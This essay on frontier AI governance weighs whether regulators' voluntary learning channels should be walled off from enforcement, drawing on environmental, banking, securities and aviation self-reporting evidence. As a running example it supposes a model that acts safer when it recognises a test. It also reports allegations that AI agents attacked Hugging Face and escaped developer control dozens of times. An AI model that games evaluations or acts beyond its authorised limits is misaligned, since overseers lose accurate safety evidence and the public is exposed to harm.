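# Keeping regulator learning channels separate from enforcement in frontier AI oversight

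## What a regulator's learning channel is and why some want it kept apart from enforcement

Governments that oversee a new technology usually know less about it than the companies that build it, and many public bodies try to narrow the gap by talking informally with those companies. Drug regulators meet manufacturers early in a product's development. Aviation authorities collect voluntary reports of near misses. Since 2023, several governments have run institutes that test artificial intelligence models, in some cases before release. Exchanges like these are learning channels, in which a public body and a company share knowledge voluntarily and neither is bound by what it says. People disagree about whether such a channel should be close to the officials who can punish the company or well away from them.

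The gap is especially wide for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all the relevant expertise is inside these companies. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, attributes this partly to regulators' small budgets, their difficulty matching private salaries, and the intellectual property rights they run into when they ask how a system works. According to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the leading companies did most evaluations of the most advanced models in-house in 2023, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had no clear channel for telling government what they had found. Ignorance of the technology has already affected legislation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's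 AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, concludes that developers need close oversight because their incentives can diverge from the public's. It also concludes that regulators need a collaborative relationship with the same developers, which is in tension with close oversight, because regulators lack expertise and information.

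Collaboration is harder when companies face legal consequences for being candid, and some of the information a regulator most needs is also evidence against the company that provides it. Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosing safety information could increase a developer's exposure to liability, and that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was not an isolated incident. He cites OpenAI's own admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that the company refused to give details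 of the full set of incidents. These are still allegations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI answered that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something every major AI lab faces. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company, so this was not a learning channel. Still, any lawyer who advises a developer on what to tell officials has reason to notice that OpenAI's admission was used in a lawsuit against it.

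### What officials can do with a disclosure

Compliance review is an official check of whether a company has met its legal duties, and it can lead to enforcement. Enforcement is the use of legal power to punish, order, delay or stop something. One agency often does both and may also run a learning channel, so the same statement from a developer can serve very different purposes depending on who hears it.

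Suppose a developer finds, weeks before release, that its new model behaves better when it recognises a test. For example, it refuses a dangerous request in an obvious test but complies when the same request looks like ordinary use. The developer's safety results then overstate how safe the model is. Kolt and colleagues list evidence that a system can deceive or manipulate among the things developers should report, which is close to this finding, though they do not discuss it specifically.

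Staff at a body with only a learning role would treat the finding as a research lead. They could redesign their own tests to be harder for the model to spot, ask other developers whether their models do the same, and warn policymakers that published scores may make models across the industry look better than they are. They could also advise the developer to hold the release, but they could not require it.

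A compliance reviewer would start from the developer's duties, asking what the company had promised in its safety plan, what it knew, and when it knew it. A dispute from February 2026 suggests how important the answers can be. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied, as Fortune (2026) reported, that its safeguards for models capable of long-range autonomy did not apply, because the model had not shown that capability in proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed the result. The company has also said that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Such a defence depends on the test results. If a developer already knew that its model acted differently when it recognised a test, a reviewer would want to know why the company relied on those results.

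An enforcer can act on what a developer tells it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes the enforcement powers that apply to the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as AI in certain regulated products. Market surveillance authorities who suspect a breach can demand technical documentation, including copies of the system's code. They can then order corrections, pull the system from the market or fine the provider. General-purpose models fall under other provisions, but these powers give a fair idea of what worries a developer that hesitates to speak to a regulator.

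### Four kinds of separation

Separation means any arrangement that keeps the learning channel from feeding enforcement. There are four main ways to do it.

- By timing: officials talk first and review later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version in which developers submit structured arguments that their models are safe while regulators have no formal power to penalise them, and governments add enforcement powers only if evidence of serious risk appears. (Submission would be compulsory, so this is not quite a learning channel, but the sequence is the same.)
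- By enforcement relief: a regulator promises, usually on conditions and for a limited time, not to punish specified conduct. Sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision on agreed terms, often work this way.
- By use limits: nobody may use what a company discloses in the channel as evidence against it. The conduct itself stays punishable if an enforcer can prove it by other means.
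- By institution: the listener has no power to punish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is the standard example. The UK Government stated at its launch that it "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) refers to by its newer name, CAISSI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Whether AISI should remain without them is now disputed in Britain.

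Governments can combine these kinds of separation. An institute without powers could take disclosures under a use limit, and a regulator could offer relief only during the first year of a new law. Combining them matters because no kind gives full protection on its own. A developer that tells AISI about the test-recognising model faces no fine from AISI, but the UK Government wrote that the institute would share its findings, where appropriate, with policymakers and regulators. Institutional separation alone doesn't limit where information goes after the institute receives it.

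The law treats three properties of an exchange separately, though people often confuse them. An exchange is non-binding if neither side has committed itself to anything, confidential if the recipient may not pass the information on, and protected if an enforcer may not use the information against the company. An exchange can have any one of these properties without the others.

The American scheme for testing models before release shows that a voluntary channel with confidentiality terms may still lack a safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields participants from legal liability. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage that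 rules out reading this section of the order as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance. The law firm Pillsbury lists confidentiality as a separate term, alongside cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections. The wording in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) also mentions requirements on "use", which might amount to a use limit or might only stop officials from exploiting trade secrets. Outsiders could not check which, because the White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, the order does not envision a safe harbour.

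Voluntary arrangements can also acquire force over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the order's review windows and other mechanisms could become de facto compliance expectations. The director of the National Security Agency already both sets the classified threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority for having no outside validation. In Europe the link to enforcement is explicit. The European Commission's guidelines and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do not bind companies, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines and to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

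Companies also face enforcers other than the federal regulator. In August 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack on the same day that the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. One of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, later issued a subpoena, which his office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A federal agency's promise not to punish the company would not, on its own, have stopped either step.

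### Capture and its routes

The main objection to separation is that it may help companies capture the people who oversee them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture broadly as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, almost every learning channel is a form of capture, since companies join partly to change what officials think. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) presents a narrower definition from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, in which capture occurs only when the regulator advances the industry's interests instead of the public's. The narrower definition is more useful because it doesn't count it as capture when a developer persuades officials to fix a badly designed test.

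Von Knebel, following Carpenter and Moss, distinguishes strong regulatory capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation much less useful than it could have been.

Money is the most familiar route. It includes campaign donations and funding that ties an agency to the companies it reviews, such as the user fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Jobs are another route, and the evidence von Knebel summarises on them is mixed. Commissioners who later work in industry tend to become friendlier to it in their last year in office, but some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average.

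A learning channel most obviously opens a regulator to influence by making it depend on companies' information. Without lying or paying anyone, a company can overwhelm officials with technical detail or share only part of what it has. The developer with the test-recognising model might hand over only the experiments in which the effect was small. Officials with no access to the model would have no way to tell, and could write guidance for the whole industry based on those selected results.

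A shared outlook is harder to observe. Officials who spend years working with a company's researchers may come to see them as colleagues, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. The EU's expert group on AI ethics shows how a group's membership can affect its decisions. According to von Knebel, four of its 52 members were ethicists, and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

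*Law Proofing the Future* lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely in general: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. The first two are also the reasons for wanting a learning channel.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that separation will make developers more candid. Developers hold back bad news because it can cost them money, delay a release or end up in a complaint, so they will say more, and sooner, to someone who cannot or will not use it against them. Araujo and colleagues argue similarly that institutes that leave regulation to other agencies are better placed to work with companies, and can then advise the regulators. Kolt and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may also discourage testing. If it does, protection could lead developers to learn more about their own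 models as well as share more of what they know.

The other prediction is that separation produces capture, or at least dependence. A company that faces no penalty for leaving things out can choose what officials learn, and the officials need its goodwill to keep their access and have little to bargain with. Araujo and colleagues also report this worry, and the concern that a voluntary relationship may weaken the appetite for effective regulation. They see a case for putting expertise and regulatory power in one agency, whose rules might then be technically sounder. Learning can also happen through law. Lewis and colleagues view the EU's AI Act as a means of learning because binding duties give everyone involved a concrete reason to invest in resolving open questions.

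However, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that giving an agency the power to decide when a model is safe enough to release would also be likely to lead to capture and politicisation. On this view, there is less reason to capture a body that has nothing to grant or refuse.

The candour prediction gains support if the same developers tell a protected listener about serious problems that they keep from an unprotected one, early enough for someone to act, and if they stop when the protection fails. A rise in the number of disclosures would not be enough, since companies can report many trivial things. The prediction loses support if developers disclose just as much to agencies that can fine them. The capture prediction gains support if outside testers, whistleblowers or courts turn up serious findings that a developer had and left out of its talks with the regulator, or if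 officials soften a test or rule after private exchanges without a technical reason. Known dangers that went unfixed because nobody in the channel could order a repair would also count against separation, even if no official had been captured.

Both predictions can come true of the same channel. A developer might reveal the test-recognition problem to an institute and, over the same months, persuade the institute's staff that the problem matters less than they had thought. Comparing developers that join voluntary channels with those that stay out is also difficult, because the ones that join may have the least to hide.

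## What makes a developer tell a regulator about a risk

A company that finds a problem in its own product can report it or keep quiet, and either choice may cost it money. The case for separation rests on a guess about how companies compare those costs, and a short formula makes the guess explicit. A developer discloses a risk when

p × S + B > u × D + C

The left side is what the developer gains by disclosing. Here p is the chance that the regulator finds the risk anyway, and S is the penalty for having kept silent, so p × S is the expected penalty that disclosing avoids. B is the help the developer gets in return, such as a government specialist's advice on a fix. The right side is what the developer loses by disclosing. Here u is the chance that the disclosure reaches an enforcer, and D is the penalty that would follow. C covers all other losses, including those from a delayed launch,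 a leak to the press or a rival learning something useful.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer knows that its model behaves better when it recognises a test. The regulator has a 5% chance of discovering this unaided, in which case having stayed silent would cost the developer $100 million. Disclosing therefore avoids an expected loss of $5 million, and it also brings help from the regulator worth $3 million, for a total benefit of $8 million. But there is a 50% chance that the disclosure reaches an enforcer, who would impose a $20 million penalty. That makes the expected penalty $10 million, and other costs of $2 million bring the total to $12 million, so the developer stays silent. If separating the learning channel from enforcement cuts the chance of the disclosure reaching an enforcer to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $1 million and the total cost to $3 million,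 so the developer discloses.

The table adds two cases in which disclosing would delay a launch. S stays at 100, B at 3 and D at 20 throughout.

| Situation | p | u | C | Gain from disclosing | Cost of disclosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel close to the enforcer | 5% | 50% | 2 | 8 | 12 | Silent |
| Separated channel | 5% | 5% | 2 | 8 | 3 | Discloses |
| Separated channel, launch delayed | 5% | 5% | 50 | 8 | 51 | Silent |
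| The same, with much better detection | 50% | 5% | 50 | 53 | 51 | Discloses |

Separation encourages disclosure by lowering the expected penalty for it, and detection does so by raising the expected penalty for silence. In the first row, the developer would have disclosed if u had been below 30%, or if p had been above 9% with no separation. Detection has a larger effect per percentage point in this example because the penalty for silence is five times the penalty after disclosure. Raising p by one point adds $1 million to the expected penalty for silence, while lowering u by one point takes $200,000 off the expected penalty after disclosure.

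Separation can save a developer at most D. If a $50 million delay is at stake, even perfect separation leaves a cost of $50 million against a gain of $8 million.

Separating learning channels from enforcement may do least to encourage disclosure of the gravest risks. A developer can tell officials about a minor flaw and still launch on schedule. If it finds that its model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, disclosing this may mean weeks of extra work while a competitor releases first. The developer may also face a heavier penalty for concealing a grave risk, which gives it a reason to disclose. But at a 5% chance of detection, that penalty (S) would have to exceed $960 million to outweigh the cost of the delay.

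How well separation works depends on what would cause the delay. If the developer fears only an enforcer's order, the $50 million belongs in D, because it arises only when the disclosure reaches the enforcer. D is then 70, and with u at 5% the cost of disclosing is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5, which is less than 8. Separation works well in that case, even for a grave risk. It does little if telling any part of government would cause the delay, for example because the company's executives couldn't then defend a launch.

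The formula treats a company as one person, but the researcher who found the problem and the lawyer who reviews the disclosure may estimate u very differently. It also treats disclosure as all or nothing, although a developer can describe part of a problem and still get most of the help. The decision depends on the company's own estimate of u, so a promise of protection has no effect if the company's lawyers distrust it.

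### Why reporting has to cost less than being caught

The economics behind the formula predates frontier AI. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to a standard account of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm.

With the numbers above, a company that breaks a rule and says nothing faces a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty, an expected cost of $5 million. If the enforcer offers a guaranteed penalty of slightly less than $5 million to anyone who reports, companies that have broken the rule will report. The expected cost of breaking the rule is almost the same as before, so the law deters about as well. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains: the enforcer saves the effort of detecting those who report, and those who report bear less risk because their sanction is certain.

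In the formula, this is the case where the company confesses directly to the enforcer (u is 100%) and B and C are zero, which leaves p × S > D. The penalty for a company that reports must be lower than the expected penalty for silence. When detection is rare, that requires a very large discount, here more than 95% off the full penalty. If reporters and non-reporters paid the same penalty, no company would report unless it was certain to be caught.

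The right discount also depends on the chance of detection. If that chance fell from 5% to 1%, the penalty for companies that report themselves would have to fall below $1 million. Self-reporting saves the enforcer work on those companies, but the enforcer must still pose a believable threat to companies that stay silent.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator who reports still pays about as much as a silent violator pays on average. In the separated channel above, the developer's expected penalty is $1 million if it discloses and $5 million if it stays silent. So when the disclosed risk involves breaking a rule, a developer that plans to disclose has less reason to follow the rule. How much this matters depends on what the developer is disclosing. Developers don't set out to train models that recognise tests, so a lighter penalty for disclosing one would hardly encourage more of them.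 But skipping promised safety tests is a choice, and protecting a developer that admits to it weakens the reason to run the tests.

### Do inspections bring confessions?

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched a policy in 1995 that resembles Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. The agency waives the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity if a company finds the violation through its own audits or compliance systems, promptly discloses it and corrects it (EPA, 1995). If the company finds the violation some other way but still promptly discloses and corrects it, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency kept stiff sanctions for everyone else.

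Learning and enforcement are not separate here, because the company confesses to the body that can fine it. In the invented example, though, a 75% discount would reduce D from 20 to 5. Disclosing would then cost 5 + 2 = 7 even if u were 100%, so the developer would disclose the risk. Reducing the penalty can therefore lead a developer to disclose even without separation.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), also by Toffel and Short, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out in a campaign that combined extra scrutiny with an invitation to disclose violations.

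In one of those campaigns, the agency used both levers, offering a lower D and threatening a higher p. It wrote to small steel mills, known as mini-mills, and encouraged them to report violations before it and the states began inspecting mini-mills more often.

Toffel and Short also review other research with similar findings. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered, and found that those that disclosed were more often in industries and regions with many inspections. Toffel and Short interpret this research as showing that companies disclose violations mostly when they fear getting caught.

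Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, however, a case-control study comparing the histories of companies that did and did not disclose, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased use of the same policy. The two results may differ because of whom the researchers compared. An agency tends to inspect places where it expects trouble, and those places have more to disclose, so inspections and disclosures could be linked even if nobody had become more afraid. An inspection can also prompt a manager to look harder at the plant and find violations the company hadn't known about. That would also be good news for an AI regulator, but it would mean that scrutiny had improved the company's knowledge rather than its willingness to disclose.

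The kinds of violations that facilities disclosed matter as much as the number of facilities that disclosed them. Some were "paperwork" failures, such as missing reports on toxic emissions, but others were illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution controls. The policy did not reduce penalties for repeat violations or for violations that had caused serious actual harm or might have presented an imminent and substantial danger. Toffel and Short also cite Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), who suggest that companies don't report significant violations under the policy because it is a "bad deal" for them. This fits the worry about grave risks, although the agency itself chose to exclude the gravest violations.

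Companies that confessed also got a benefit that the agency had carefully avoided promising. Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected a facility less after it disclosed, especially if it had a good past record. This "inspection holiday", as they call it, is part of B in the formula. It could reward honest companies and free inspectors to visit others, but it could also tempt a company to confess to a small problem to keep inspectors away from a large one.

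The later evidence on this temptation is fairly reassuring. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the version prepared for a law and economics journal, found that companies that disclosed and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that the lighter scrutiny was warranted. In an earlier version, however, Toffel reported that the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean past records. A regulator that treats every disclosure as a sign of good character would misjudge some of the companies it most needs to watch.

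### Strict regulators and accurate reports

Banks offer a different kind of test, because US law already requires them to report and the open question is whether their reports are accurate. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) studied call reports, the regular accounts that US banks file with their regulators. They asked whether strict regulators make banks correct these reports more often, or whether such regulators hold back for fear that bad news will destabilise the financial system.

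Strictness was hard to measure because a regulator may look strict only because it oversees worse banks. Many American commercial banks have both a state and a federal regulator. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the researchers used a measure that compares state regulators' confidential ratings with federal regulators' ratings of the same banks. A state counts as lenient if its ratings are consistently more favorable. This comparison removes much of the effect of differences in bank quality.

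Costello and colleagues used data from 2001 to 2010 to study whether commercial banks had to restate their accounts, particularly where errors had overstated their capital (the cushion that absorbs losses). Banks under stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to restate, and to report lower income when they did. The study found that the effect was strongest in the run-up to economic downturns and among banks with riskier assets. It found little evidence that strict regulators were lenient with banks to keep markets calm.

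The effect of regulators' strictness became stronger and statistically significant in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and weakened after 2008. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers' explanation that even lax regulators increased their oversight once everyone could see the problem. Strictness made the most difference while the danger was still easy to overlook, which is when an AI regulator would most want to hear about a new risk.

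Still, these banks did not become more forthcoming. Examiners found errors in their reports and forced them to make corrections. This is evidence about p and about the power to order corrections, but it is little evidence of whether a banker would volunteer a worry in conversation. The examiners also had accounting rules to check the reports against, whereas nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a developer has correctly estimated how often its model behaves differently under test.

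The study also assumes that a restatement is a sign of transparency. This is reasonable when regulators find errors that banks would have left in place, but the number of corrections does not show how many errors remain. A strict regulator could cause more restatements while banks became better at hiding whatever it did not check.

Restating its accounts can cost a bank money even when no regulator fines it. Marsh and Roman (2018), in *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline*, explain that depositors may withdraw their money or demand higher interest, and that borrowers may go elsewhere. Costs like these belong in C. Confidentiality would reduce them, but a use limit wouldn't, because the bank's customers can act on whatever they learn. A developer worried about its customers or share price may care more about who hears a disclosure than about whether an enforcer can use it.

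### When strictness backfires

Some research on companies' admissions does not support making regulators tougher. Pfarrer and colleagues examined more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily restated their earnings after past wrongdoing. Informal pressure from industry peers was associated with more voluntary restatements, while formal sanctions from regulators were associated with fewer.

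The formula suggests how this finding and the environmental and banking results could all be right, though they seem to conflict. "Strict" can mean that a regulator looks harder or that it punishes more heavily. Looking harder raises p, which increases the expected penalty for silence without changing the expected loss from disclosing. Heavier punishment for everyone raises both S and D. Doubling both penalties in the first example raises the gain from disclosing from 8 to 13 and the loss from 12 to 22, so the developer has a stronger reason to keep quiet. Tougher penalties help only if they fall mainly on silence, or if detection is already so good that p × S is larger than u × D.

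Peer pressure may work through C, because the first company to admit a problem looks uniquely careless, while the fifth looks normal. If so, an AI regulator might hear more by asking all the leading developers the same question at once than by waiting for one to volunteer. But there are few leading developers, and each may worry that its rivals will answer less honestly.

Companies will act on an offer of leniency only if the leniency is real. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, began a leniency program for cooperative companies in 2001 and made its policies much more explicit in 2010. *A Regime Shift in the SEC Enforcement Cooperation Program* (Leone, Li and Liu) compared what happened to cooperative companies before and after the change. It examined accounting restatements that lowered reported income and scored each company on four actions: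 investigating itself, reporting promptly, disclosing the matter prominently and replacing executives.

From 2002 to 2010, companies that cooperated more with the SEC were treated worse. Each extra point on the cooperation score came with a 4.2% higher probability of enforcement and $2.04 million more in penalties. From 2011 to 2014, however, each extra point came with a 4.6% lower probability of enforcement and $2.55 million less in penalties. The SEC had also begun to publish formal cooperation agreements and describe companies' cooperation in more detail, so lawyers could point to precedents when advising clients to come forward.

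In the first period, companies with the most serious misconduct may have cooperated most because they expected to be caught, which would make cooperation look harmful even if it helped them. The reversal is harder to explain this way, unless the kind of company that cooperated also changed around 2010.

Companies adapted to the new rewards, though unevenly. Leone and colleagues found some evidence that companies under investigation replaced executives more often after 2010 and carried out fewer independent investigations. Replacing executives had begun to benefit companies, but an independent investigation still left a company worse off unless it passed the findings to the SEC. This should trouble a regulator that wants developers to search for dangers in their own models, because the program led companies to investigate themselves less.

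Kolt and colleagues' concern that disclosure duties might discourage testing is therefore more than theoretical. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it applies only after a developer has found a risk.

### When the risk is not a violation

All these studies concern rule-breaking or incorrect accounts, but many of the things an AI regulator wants to hear about involve neither. A model may recognise when it is being tested, or be unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, without its developer having broken any law. S is then small, perhaps some embarrassment and a few lost customers, so even excellent detection gives the developer little reason to tell the regulator.

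D may be small as well, in which case the decision depends mostly on B and C. A developer with nothing to fear from the enforcer will talk if the regulator's help is worth more than the delay and the risk of a leak. A regulator might then gain more from hiring specialists whose advice developers want, and from keeping secrets well, than from a stronger promise not to punish. Some evidence suggests that goodwill achieves little by itself. Toffel and Short review several evaluations of voluntary programs that asked companies to go beyond the law, including some in areas where the regulator had no power to sanction anyone. These programs had very little effect. However, they aimed at goals such as lower pollution, and it is probably easier to get a company to share information than to get it to change its operations.

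D may also not stay small, because a disclosure creates a dated record that the developer knew about a danger. If the model later causes harm, an official or private plaintiff with no connection to the agency that received the disclosure could use that record as evidence that a lawful launch was reckless. So a developer estimating u has to consider enforcers who don't yet have a case.

Legislators can give developers a stronger reason to report certain risks by creating a legal duty to do so and making silence an offence, even when the developer has broken no other rule. Reporting those risks is then no longer voluntary, but a learning channel can operate alongside the duty and receive reports of risks the duty doesn't cover.

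The studies mostly don't address the central question about separation. The environmental agency, the bank examiners and the SEC could all punish the companies they heard from, so u was always close to 100%. Their experience is evidence about detection and discounts. Aviation's reporting programs come closer to testing u, because they limit what officials may do with a report.

Separation could also discourage disclosure. Environmental inspectors can visit a factory whether or not its owner cooperates, but the only outsiders able to find a hidden problem in an unreleased AI model may be the specialists in the learning channel. A strict wall between them and the enforcer would lower p along with u. In the second row of the table, the developer discloses because 8 is more than 3. If p dropped to zero, the developer would gain 3 and lose 3 by disclosing, so it would have no incentive to do so.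 A regulator that builds the wall therefore needs another way to find what developers keep to themselves, such as independent testers, whistleblowers or its own inspectors.

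## Limits on using disclosed information: evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

American aviation has kept a safety reporting channel separate from enforcement since 1976. Anyone who sees something unsafe, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system is run by NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, receives the lessons from these reports without the reporters' names. Aviation also has radar, witnesses and inspectors to catch people who stay silent.

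### How a report reaches the regulator

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to an altitude that a controller has assigned to another aircraft, but nobody is hurt. The pilot reports this to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name and contact details. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he directed the reporting system, describes how NASA handles the report.

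1. A lawyer with an aviation background checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached. The FAA receives both.
2. An expert analyst reads every other report and phones the reporter if more detail would help.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and posts it back, keeping no copy. The strip is the pilot's proof of having reported.
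4. Analysts delete the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify them.
5. The anonymous version goes into a database. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

Federal regulation 14 CFR 91.25 forbids the FAA from using reports submitted to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, unless they concern crimes or accidents. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), its circular setting out the program's current terms, NASA has never breached the reporting system's confidentiality.

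Under this use limit, the FAA can still investigate the wrong climb and make a formal finding of a violation if radar recorded it. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

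Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots report to NASA, which has no enforcement powers. Rules limit how the FAA can use the reports, and the agency waives penalties for some violations. These two protections cover different conduct. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use the pilot's report as evidence. A pilot who has an accident loses both protections.

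### Why the FAA handed its program to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, and the following spring the agency invited pilots and controllers to report hazards. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) offered more relief from discipline than pilots get today. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases such as gross negligence, crimes and accidents. It would also keep names secret if asked in writing, as far as the law allowed.

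Pilots didn't trust the FAA's offer. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this partly to an earlier study of near collisions. Aviation groups had supplied information for that study and believed that the FAA then manipulated or left out data. Most aviation organisations opposed the new program. The FAA asked NASA to act as an "honest broker", and NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

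NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's own program at about tenfold, which would imply that the FAA had been getting roughly 150 reports a quarter. That figure comes from testimony to Congress by aviation groups that wanted to keep the system's protections, so it is best read as approximate. By 1979 the system was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, though its designers had expected 2,000. The number later reached 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

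This is unusually direct evidence for institutional separation, because the FAA had already offered relief from penalties and the main change was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA. NASA also removed names from every report without waiting for a request, and pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members. Their support probably brought in many reports, but they gave it only after NASA became involved.

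Relief from penalties also encouraged reporting. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a program for reporting near collisions that initially included immunity. When the agency withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the program.

In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the ASRS waiver. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton answered that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If Burton was right, the waiver itself blocked about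 a third of the cases Bond attributed to it.

They compromised. Since July 1979 the waiver has protected only the person who reports, and the FAA finishes its investigation even when someone has reported. That year the FAA also wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations. Reports kept rising over the following years, so the narrower waiver evidently didn't ruin the system. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but that it needed the limit on using reports.

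Reports may not need to go to an independent body once people trust the rules. In 2008 the FAA, which employs most American air traffic controllers, began a separate reporting program for them, in which a committee that includes a union member reviews each report. Rosenkrans (2012) found that the program drew far more reports from controllers than ASRS historically had. ASRS officials, who receive copies, also judged the new reports more candid and detailed.

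### Denmark's before and after

In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. Christensen (2007) told other regulators in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three Amsterdam controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off. The court did not punish them, but Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50% drop in reporting, according to Moxon.

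In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that protects people from prosecution and discipline if they report an aviation incident within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* lists the exceptions, which include accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

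Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, about a 65-fold increase, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of "losses of separation", the most serious category, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, only about tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. These figures suggest that controllers had previously reported almost nothing except losses of separation, so most of the new reports must have concerned lesser problems, such as equipment faults and departures from procedure.

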